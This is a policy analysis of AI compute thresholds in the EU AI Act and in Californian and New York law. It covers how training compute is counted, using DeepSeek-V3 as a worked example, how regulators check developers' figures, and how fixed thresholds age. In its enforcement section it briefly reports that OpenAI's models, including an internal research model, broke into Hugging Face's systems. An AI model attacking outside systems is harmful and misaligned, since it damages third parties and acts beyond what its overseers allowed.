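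New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, if this cost more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with little compute, so a compute threshold alone would miss these models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

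Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws for the most advanced models, but none had passed by December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also defines the systems it covers by 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with no cost or revenue test. Developers would have to submit these systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release.

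| Law | Compute figure | Other test | Main duties | Who can change the figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data; clusters of 10^20 a second | None | Reports to the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Commission can designate other models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
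| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations; 3 x 10^25 for fine-tuning | Cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, means of shutdown, audits | State agency, from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
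| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports | Legislature | Signed; applies from January 2027 |

### The 2026 amendment and the unchanged figure

In July 2025 the Commission was already planning to update the 10^25 figure. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief the member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a highly cited AI researcher and prominent voice on AI risk, was among the experts who supported both a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

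In October 2025, the European Commission published a set of outside studies to inform its work on the Act. They included work on compute, on how to identify high-impact capabilities, and on using a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

A month later the Commission proposed a general amendment of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, and left the threshold out. It could change the number alone and preferred not to tie the change to a wider reform. The industry group CCIA, whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, complained that the proposal had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Google's best models would be above any figure the Commission is likely to choose, so raising the threshold would mainly exempt Google's smaller models and those of companies such as Mistral.

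The amendment became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It responded to delays in the technical standards that providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, need in order to comply. The last of the postponed deadlines is now August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. Article 51 of the consolidated text of 27 July still has the 10^25 threshold.

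The separate update has not arrived either. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. That is unfortunate, because a higher threshold would leave more models to case-by-case designation, which depends on those criteria.

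By April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, although experts and governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months, in line with Clark's forecast. He described a conflict between keeping the law up to date and keeping it predictable for companies. The European AI Board, where the member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November 2026. Uuk's (2026) summary of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* includes a review of recent technology but no new threshold.

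American officials changed the MTOPS limit seven times in the nine years or so to 2002. The Commission has not changed its figure in the three years since negotiators agreed on it, though the legal procedure for changing it is easier than the one Congress imposed on the President in 1997. Part of the reason is that an outdated export limit blocked sales by American manufacturers, who lobbied for each increase, while an outdated AI threshold brings paperwork and testing that large developers mostly do already.

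In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarised, The Future Society and other groups argued that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026 as new models gained dangerous cyberattack abilities. They asked for full enforcement of the existing rules and did not treat the number of regulated models as a problem. This gives some support for keeping the threshold low, but more for strict duties on the most capable models. Even if the best models become dangerous, not every model above 10^25 necessarily does.

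### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish violations. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, held talks with providers instead. Most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

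Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted the procedural rules for such cases on 20 July 2026.

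The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

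These incidents exposed a gap in the thresholds' reach. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally played the broadest confirmed part in the attack. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider places on the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can come under the Act without public release. If she is wrong, a company could train a model far above 10^25 and have no duties to the Commission as long as it kept the model to itself.

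The open letter raised a more basic problem: the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify their claims, including those about compute. The number of operations used to train a model can't be reliably determined from the finished model, so the AI Office has to work from the developer's own records. By contrast, the American export rule of January 2026 at least has a laboratory check samples of the chips in each shipment.

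## Disputes over how to count training compute

HPL uses a formula to set the number of operations for each problem size, so nobody has to count them. Training has no such formula, because each developer trains a different model on different data, often in several stages. Heim and Koessler noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. Without one, two honest developers could reach quite different totals from similar records.

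The closest thing to a standard for counting training compute is an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission issued the guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties for these models began. They explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, but the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

### Two methods and a margin of error

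The European Commission (2025) describes two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N x L x H x U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak which the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model for generating images that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. With a peak of 300 teraFLOP/s and an assumed share of 50%, the total is

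200,000 x 3,600 x 3 x 10^14 x 0.5 ≈ 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP.

The second method starts from the model's architecture. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 x P x D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how to correct each parameter, and this takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, checked the effect on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gave 3.8 x 10^25 and a detailed count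 4.06 x 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

Providers may use either method or another, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and write down their assumptions. A provider that reports 7.8 x 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 10.1 x 10^24, just over the EU's threshold, and still be within the margin. LineShine's lead over El Capitan on the Top500 is only 21.5%, so a ranking with this tolerance could not have established which machine was faster.

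Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical because the compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% difference equals a little more than two months of growth. This reasoning works well for the leading companies, which pass any threshold by a wide margin. It is less helpful for a smaller company near 10^25, where the method may decide whether the extra duties apply.

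The two methods often disagree by more than 30%. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that providers report both estimates, though the Commission asks for only one, and that regulators use a mean of the two. Their main text recommends the geometric mean but their annex recommends the harmonic mean, and the choice can change a model's legal status. If the estimates are 0.8 x 10^25 and 1.3 x 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 x 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.99 x 10^25, below it.

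### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek (2024) published enough about its V3 model for anyone to try both methods. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, including 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later adjustments.

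The architecture method gives

6 x 37 x 10^9 x 14.8 x 10^12 ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

At the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the chip-hours amount to

2.788 x 10^6 x 3,600 x 9.89 x 10^14 ≈ 9.9 x 10^24 FLOP,

and at the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, to about 2.0 x 10^25. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, so there is some reason to use the higher rate. One model thus has totals at a third of the EU threshold, almost exactly on it, and at twice the threshold.

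The two hardware totals, however, give the most computation the chips could have done. The AI Act counts the computation "used for" training, so a provider has to multiply these totals by U, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, which heavily affects the result.

| Peak speed | Share achieved | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50% | 5.0 x 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 33% | 3.3 x 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 9.9 x 10^24 |
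| 8-bit | 17% | 3.3 x 10^24 |

The rows with 33% and 17% necessarily match the architecture method, because those shares were calculated by dividing that method's total by the theoretical total. The match is informative only if the shares are realistic. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20 to 60%, so 33% is ordinary. A share of 17% is a little low, probably because DeepSeek ran only part of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

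The 50% rows use the share of peak performance that the Commission assumed in its examples. With the 8-bit peak, this puts V3 less than 1% below the threshold, at three times the architecture figure. A developer that measured the share its chips achieved would avoid this error. For V3, the architecture method is the better guide because it counts operations directly. It puts pre-training at about a third of 10^25. The later stages took only 4% of the chip-hours, so including them would still leave V3 below the threshold.

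### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It derives this rule from the AI Act's preamble, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Compute that a finished model uses to answer users does not count. For the lower figure of 10^23, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only the compute that directly helps to update the parameters, so a model can have two official totals.

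California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later changes to a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it leaves open several questions that the European Commission has answered.

| Item | European Commission | California's SB 53 | Proposal by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts | Counts |
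| Synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | No rule | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | No rule | Do not count |
| Merged models | Compute of the combined models counts | No rule | Shared base counts once |
| Changes by another firm | That firm becomes a provider above a third of the original compute | Only the firm's own compute counts towards its duties | Original compute plus the changes |

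Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset. Heim and Koessler would leave it out and count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute, and that a company may fine-tune the same model many times. They also accept that fine-tuning can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a rule that ignores it can miss large gains in ability.

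Their second argument weakened soon afterwards. DeepSeek spent 0.2% of V3's chip-hours on the stages after pre-training, but about 20% of the compute for R1, a model it trained to reason step by step. Heim also co-authored the 2025 study, which counts these stages. The Commission goes further and asks providers to track a model's total compute throughout its life, so a model released below the threshold can cross it through later updates.

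The compute used in reinforcement learning, the method behind much of R1's reasoning, is harder to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. Most of the computing can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP, roughly 540 times the 10^11 FLOP needed to learn from it, so a count that left out the attempts would have missed nearly all of the compute.

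The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning. Its rule for synthetic data probably covers the attempts a model makes during this training, since they are text that the model generates for training and the developer keeps private. The annex excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts, but has no specific rule for the compute that model uses to score them.

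Synthetic data causes the clearest disagreement. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would count none of it if another developer could use the same samples, treating them like text by human authors. They point out that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote. They also want the rules to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. The Commission's rule covers private data whether the developer generates or buys it, but a buyer seldom knows how much compute the seller used.

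Distillation leaves a larger gap in the count. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a large model, then uses 10^24 to train a small one on its outputs. The small model's count includes its own training and the operations used to generate the outputs, but not the 10^26 used to train the large model. New York's legislature tried to cover such models with a separate cost test in its first version of the RAISE Act.

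The treatment of failed experiments is less controversial. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learned from it, and DeepSeek left its earlier research out of the 2.788 million hours. If a developer generates a hundred samples and trains the model on only ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all hundred. It does not count the compute used in a data-generation experiment if the developer discarded all the results.

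Some exclusions are also hard to apply with the hardware method. To save memory, developers often delete a model's intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The Commission lets providers exclude the repeated work, but chip-hours include it, so a provider using the hardware method has to estimate it and subtract it.

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 x 10^24 operations, makes two copies, trains each for another 1.5 x 10^24 and merges them. The total is 9 x 10^24, below the EU threshold, if the base is counted once, but 1.5 x 10^25, above the threshold, if each copy's full history is counted. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once, and the Commission's annex does not settle the question. If the developer instead joined existing models as parts of a larger one,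 Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part. They admit that this could help a company hide operations, though they had seen no sign of companies doing so. They also warn that adding up the compute of every merged model could discourage a useful technique, because merging adds much less ability than one would expect from the total.

In the EU, a firm that changes another firm's model normally becomes a provider with duties of its own if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For V3, that would be about 1.1 x 10^24 operations. The Commission set the limit as a fraction because the same change, such as training on a given amount of extra text, takes more compute on a larger model.

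The one-third limit produces odd results for the largest models. A firm could use 3 x 10^25 operations to modify a model that took 10^26 to train and stay below the limit, although a new model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. If the firm did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would fall to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24. Both limits are only indications, and the Commission still judges each case on its facts. In California, a firm becomes a "frontier developer" only if its own compute for the model passes 10^26 operations, so almost nobody who modifies another company's model will qualify.

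### Models and chips that fit the count badly

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses a routing step to pick a few of them for each token. Only the 37 billion parameters active for each token therefore belong in the formula. Using all 671 billion would give a total of 6.0 x 10^25, which is 18 times as high and well over the EU threshold. The Commission offers its short formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Its general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and it gives the right result for V3 if the provider counts only the operations the chips performed.

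Changes in number format also complicate the count. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, whereas MTOPS gave shorter numbers less weight and the limits on AI chips multiply speed by bit length. Equal counting suits a training-compute threshold better. Erben and colleagues report that models with the same operation count perform almost equally well whether they were trained with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Equal counting works less well for some experimental models with single-bit weights, which replace most multiplications with much simpler steps. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. With that factor, a model of V3's size would have a total of about 9 x 10^22 operations, below even the threshold for a general-purpose model.

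However, the 0.16 comes from energy measurements, not from a count of operations. A multiplication and an addition together took 7.66 picojoules on a 16-bit model and 0.20 on a one-bit model. A one-bit model still performs roughly one addition per parameter, so a literal count would fall much less. Counting by energy would also contradict the rule that all operations count equally, which Erben and colleagues themselves support.

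Neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips would be harder still to include. Their artificial neurons exchange brief signals called spikes, and a circuit works only when a spike reaches it. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that FLOP thresholds are "inapplicable" to this kind of computing and could miss powerful systems. Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, on which researchers ran a language model with 3 billion parameters using 4-bit whole numbers. This shows that AI can do useful work with hardly any floating-point arithmetic. But the researchers were running a finished model, and the thresholds apply to training, so the example is weak evidence that anyone could soon train a leading model outside the count.

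Whole-number arithmetic is the more immediate gap. A developer that trained mainly with whole numbers could argue that it had used very few of the floating-point operations that the AI Act counts. Biden's order and SB 53 count integer operations too. Heim and Koessler use the broader term "operations", in case training moves away from floating-point numbers. Their term would also cover spikes, but a law that adopted it would have to define how many operations a spike counts as. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its FLOP total, so a developer that trained with whole numbers would not necessarily escape the Act's systemic-risk rules.

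### Whose figures regulators use

The LINPACK benchmark checks its own answer, and a site with the same machine can repeat the run, but training compute has no comparable check. A provider that passes 10^25 floating-point operations sends the Commission an estimate with two significant figures and a description of its method. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States under Biden's order and the voluntary British system all relied on developers' figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

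Comparing the two counting methods offers a modest check. Erben and colleagues suggest that a more than tenfold difference between the results would be evidence of a false report. DeepSeek's figures are well within that limit, because they imply that its chips ran at 33% of their 16-bit peak. If the company had declared only half its chip-hours, the implied share would have been 66%, which is above the usual range and would have given an inspector reason to ask questions. But DeepSeek supplied both sets of figures, and a company that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor would pass this check.

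Outsiders know much less about most other models. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. At 312 teraFLOP/s each, the chips have a combined peak of 7.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s. Large training runs usually last two to four months and reach 20 to 60% of peak speed, so an analyst who knew only the chip count would get a range of

7.8 x 10^18 x 0.2 x 60 days ≈ 8 x 10^24 FLOP

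to

7.8 x 10^18 x 0.6 x 120 days ≈ 4.9 x 10^25 FLOP.

The EU threshold of 10^25 operations lies inside this range, and Epoch AI's estimate of 2 x 10^25 for GPT-4 lies near the middle. Estimates like these can easily separate a run of 10^24 from one of 10^26, and regulators can use them to decide which companies to question. They are not precise enough to prove that a company reporting 9 x 10^24 used more than 10^25.

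An inspector could also compare models' test results with their declared compute and investigate any that do unusually well for the amount declared. V3 would probably have attracted attention, because DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models of 2024 with about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the older GPT-4. Better methods may explain this. The check would often flag the most efficient developers along with any dishonest ones.

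Cloud companies hold better evidence, because they bill customers for chips and time. Their records give an upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used for training. But some AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the cloud company, and a customer could split the work among several clouds. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

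Software can recognise AI training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. In a test Ansari cites, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The test took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has shown how well the software would work against a company that tried to disguise its training. Power readings alone are weaker evidence, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run.

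Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record floating-point operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. Ansari cites estimates that a counter the owner could not alter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Erben and colleagues see whistleblower protection as one of the few ways until then to learn about a training run that a company has chosen not to report.

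## How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Even if regulators could count training compute exactly, they would have to compare it with a threshold chosen years earlier. As companies spend more on computing, more models exceed the threshold, including ones lawmakers never meant to cover. Better training methods also make models below the threshold more capable, so the law misses models as capable as those lawmakers had in mind.

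### How many models pass 10^25

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models companies will release above various training-compute thresholds up to the end of 2028. The forecast uses 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. It leaves out 2024 because the database runs some months behind releases. A model qualifies for the database if it has more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users, a record result on a recognised test, or clear historical importance.

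The forecast has three steps:

1. They project the total compute that the world will use for AI. One earlier forecast had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs implied 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which makes 4.1-fold.
2. They assign 40% of this total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
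3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9%.

They ran this calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs, such as the largest model's share of a year's training compute (from 5 to 50%). The table gives their median count of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

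| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The count of models above a fixed threshold accelerates because each tenfold band of training compute holds roughly the same number of new models, about 15 a year in the forecast. Each band gets about a tenth of the compute of the band above it, but its models are also about a tenth of the size. The number of new models above the threshold each year is therefore about 15 for every factor of ten between the threshold and the largest run. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that gap widens by about 0.6 of a factor of ten, which adds about nine models to each year's total. The forecast's medians follow this pattern, with 22 new models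 above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked the method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. In 2023, four models were above 10^25, matching the method's median. This is a weak test because the method uses data from the same years.

Epoch AI has also counted models one by one, up to about the middle of 2025. It found 33 above 10^25 and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out being above. That is on course for the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, but the count is rough. Only nine of the 33 estimates are labelled "high-precision", and ten are labelled "speculative". Where a developer had disclosed too little, the researchers inferred compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models with known totals.

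Six of the 33 models have training-compute estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, so with the European Commission's 30% margin of error, any of them could fall on either side of the 10^25 threshold. One of the six is Mistral Large, whose estimate of 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP is consistent with Jack Clark's guess about its cost.

The number of models with duties under the AI Act will differ from these counts. The Act does not apply to models that companies offer only outside Europe, and it may not treat video generators as general-purpose. Firms that modify other companies' models could add to the total. The database's poor coverage of small models is a larger problem for the later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, only 156 of them notable. The largest run at the time was more than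 a thousand times bigger than 10^23. By 2028 the largest runs will probably be about a thousand times bigger than 10^25, so the forecast of 103 to 306 models could likewise be too low by a factor of two or more.

Epoch AI forecast that about 30 models would exceed 10^26, the threshold in the American laws, by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 forecast was 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

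### The distance to the largest runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be a tenth the size of the new largest run after 17 months, and a hundredth after less than three years.

When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest training run with a known compute estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 x 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. xAI's Grok-3 reached about 4.6 x 10^26 in February 2025. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Gemini, the largest runs of December 2026 use about 6 x 10^27 operations, or 600 times the threshold.

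That last figure is an extrapolation, but machines of the right size exist. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, it would deliver

1.5 x 10^6 x 9.89 x 10^14 x 0.4 ≈ 5.9 x 10^20 FLOP/s.

It would perform 10^25 operations in under five hours, about as long as LineShine's LINPACK run took, and 4.6 x 10^27 in 90 days. Its owner probably does not devote the whole site to one model for three months, but a model could far exceed the European threshold with much less computation than that.

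### More ability below the threshold

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for better data, model designs and training recipes that produce the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that existing estimates of this progress ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the lower rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves every 14 months, and at the higher rate every five months. Neither rate is settled, since the estimates are based on several years of earlier models.

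DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, but it is useful to compare with GPT-4 because its compute is known fairly well. It took about 3.3 x 10^24 operations to train, while Epoch AI estimates 2.1 x 10^25 for GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3 in December 2024. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored about 36% and V3 scored 59%.

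The companies did not run the tests in the same way, and the MMLU questions had been public for years, so some may have been in V3's training data. The gap on GPQA is too wide for such differences to explain all of it. A model that the AI Act presumes to be harmless enough for the lighter rules therefore outperformed the model that the Commission had named as an example of the most advanced. V3 was trained with 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4 and was released 21 months later, a fall of about 2.9-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range. That rate understates the progress because V3 is also the better model, but the figure for GPT-4's compute is only an estimate.

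Epoch AI found the same effect when it inferred compute from test scores. The scores of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B suggested that its training took 1.5 x 10^25 operations. It actually took 7.9 x 10^24, so a regulator relying on scores would have placed the model above the threshold even though its training compute was below it.

The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep it at the same distance from the largest runs, but lower it to keep it at the same level of ability. The table applies the rate of each kind of ageing to the three years since December 2023.

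| What the update would keep constant | Yearly change | 10^25 in December 2023 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest runs | 5 times higher | 1.3 x 10^27 |
| Cost of the training chips | 1.49 times higher | 3.3 x 10^25 |
| Ability, with slow algorithmic progress | 1.8 times lower | 1.7 x 10^24 |
| Ability, with fast algorithmic progress | 5.3 times lower | 6.7 x 10^22 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 19,000, so whether the European figure is outdated, as industry groups claim, depends on what it is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. A legislature worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen, would have reason to lower it. The thousandfold rise in export limits up to 2002 only followed the market, although a computer useful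 for weapons design in 1996 was just as useful in 2002.

### What the Top500's moving line shows

The Top500's line moves by itself, with the speed of the 500th machine. It was 422 megaFLOP/s in June 1993 and 2.66 petaFLOP/s in June 2026, according to TOP500. That is a rise of 6.3 million times in 33 years:

(2.66 x 10^15 ÷ 4.22 x 10^8)^(1/33) ≈ 1.61,

or 61% a year. The average hides a sharp slowdown.

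| Period | Entry speed at the start and end | Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2021 | 422 megaFLOP/s to 1.52 petaFLOP/s | 71% | 15 months |
| June 2021 to June 2026 | 1.52 to 2.66 petaFLOP/s | 12% | about 6 years |

A fixed threshold set during the fast period would have stopped singling out the fastest machines within about a decade. The fastest machine on the first list, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, reached 59.7 gigaFLOP/s, 141 times the speed of the slowest. At 71% growth a year, the slowest machine on the list would have reached that speed after about nine years, and a threshold that only one computer met in 1993 would then have covered all 500. Roadrunner was the only machine above one petaFLOP/s in June 2008, and by June 2019 every machine on the list was above it. Training compute grows much faster, and at fivefold a year it increases 141-fold in about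 three years.

If the speed needed to enter the list keeps growing at its recent pace of 12% a year, a threshold set at LineShine's speed would take some 60 years to include the whole list. Growth in the entry speed has slowed because few new machines arrive to push old ones off. The last machine on the June 2026 list had ranked 475th six months earlier, so only about 25 had dropped out. 翁 reports that the entry speed rose 7.3% in the six months to November 2026, reaching 2.857 petaFLOP/s. Speed has also concentrated at the top of the list. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, a blog post that uses the list's own figures, shows the entry speed rising 21%, from 2.13 petaFLOP/s in June 2024 to 2.57 in November 2025, while the total speed of all 500 machines rose 83%.

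A moving threshold therefore reflects only the machines that people submit. This did no harm in the supercomputer rankings, because a place on the list carries no legal duties.

### Delegated acts, reviews and legislation

The European Commission has the quickest existing procedure for changing a threshold. Even a prompt delegated act could wait up to six months for objections, during which the largest training runs grow about 2.2-fold. That delay is a minor problem. The larger one is that an executive body with discretion has to either resist governments and companies that want a particular number or put off the choice. The Commission has so far not changed the figure.

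California legislators will receive yearly recommendations from 2027 but must still pass a bill to change the state's compute threshold. Training compute grows fivefold in a year at the present rate, and legislators may decline to act. However, the process gives companies public reasons and a debate before anything changes. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 wanted more flexibility. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency might require "very frequent" updates of compute thresholds. They also wanted a way to replace the measure itself as well as update its value. Most people who commented on thresholds in the draft report agreed that these cannot stay fixed, but they disagreed about whether to use compute at all.

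Commerce kept the obsolete unit MTOPS for years because Congress had written it into law, which supports the point about replacing the measure. The AI Act is better in this respect, because the Commission can also add to the benchmarks and indicators it uses alongside compute. In a state where only ordinary legislation can change the law, developers can rely on the threshold for years, but this also helps any developer who has found a way to stay below it.

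### Automatic adjustment

A law can also contain a formula for updating its threshold. SB 1047's cost test would have done this in part, but too slowly. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a fixed compute threshold that starts level with the largest run falls to a tenth of the largest run in 17 months. A fixed cost threshold takes about 22 months, five months longer.

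A legislature could instead write a growth rate into the law, such as a fivefold increase every year. This is the only method of keeping the threshold up to date that would let developers know it years ahead. But the actual growth rate may change. Suppose the Top500's founders had decided in June 2021 to raise the list's entry speed by 71% a year, the rate of the previous 28 years. By June 2026 a machine would have needed about 22 petaFLOP/s to qualify. That speed actually earned 100th place, so the schedule would have excluded four fifths of the list.

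AI training could slow down in the same way if power or money ran short. A schedule that raises the threshold faster than training compute grows would eventually exempt everybody, and the companies that benefit would have no reason to ask for a correction. A sensible schedule would lapse on a set date unless someone renewed it.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds that move with the largest model trained so far. Their median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of that model's training compute, with 90% intervals that together run from 6 to 35. The number is 6 to 8 a year within a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30. These numbers stay level because, as noted earlier, each tenfold band holds about as many models as the next, so a regulator could plan its staff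 around them.

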